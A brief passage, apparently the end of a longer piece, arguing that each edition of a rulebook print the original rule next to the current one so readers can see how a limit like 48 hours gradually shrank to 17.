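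Finally, each edition should print the original rule beside the current one. A reader who sees "48 hours" next to "17 hours" will ask why the number fell, even if ten managers in a row each had a good reason to reduce it a little.
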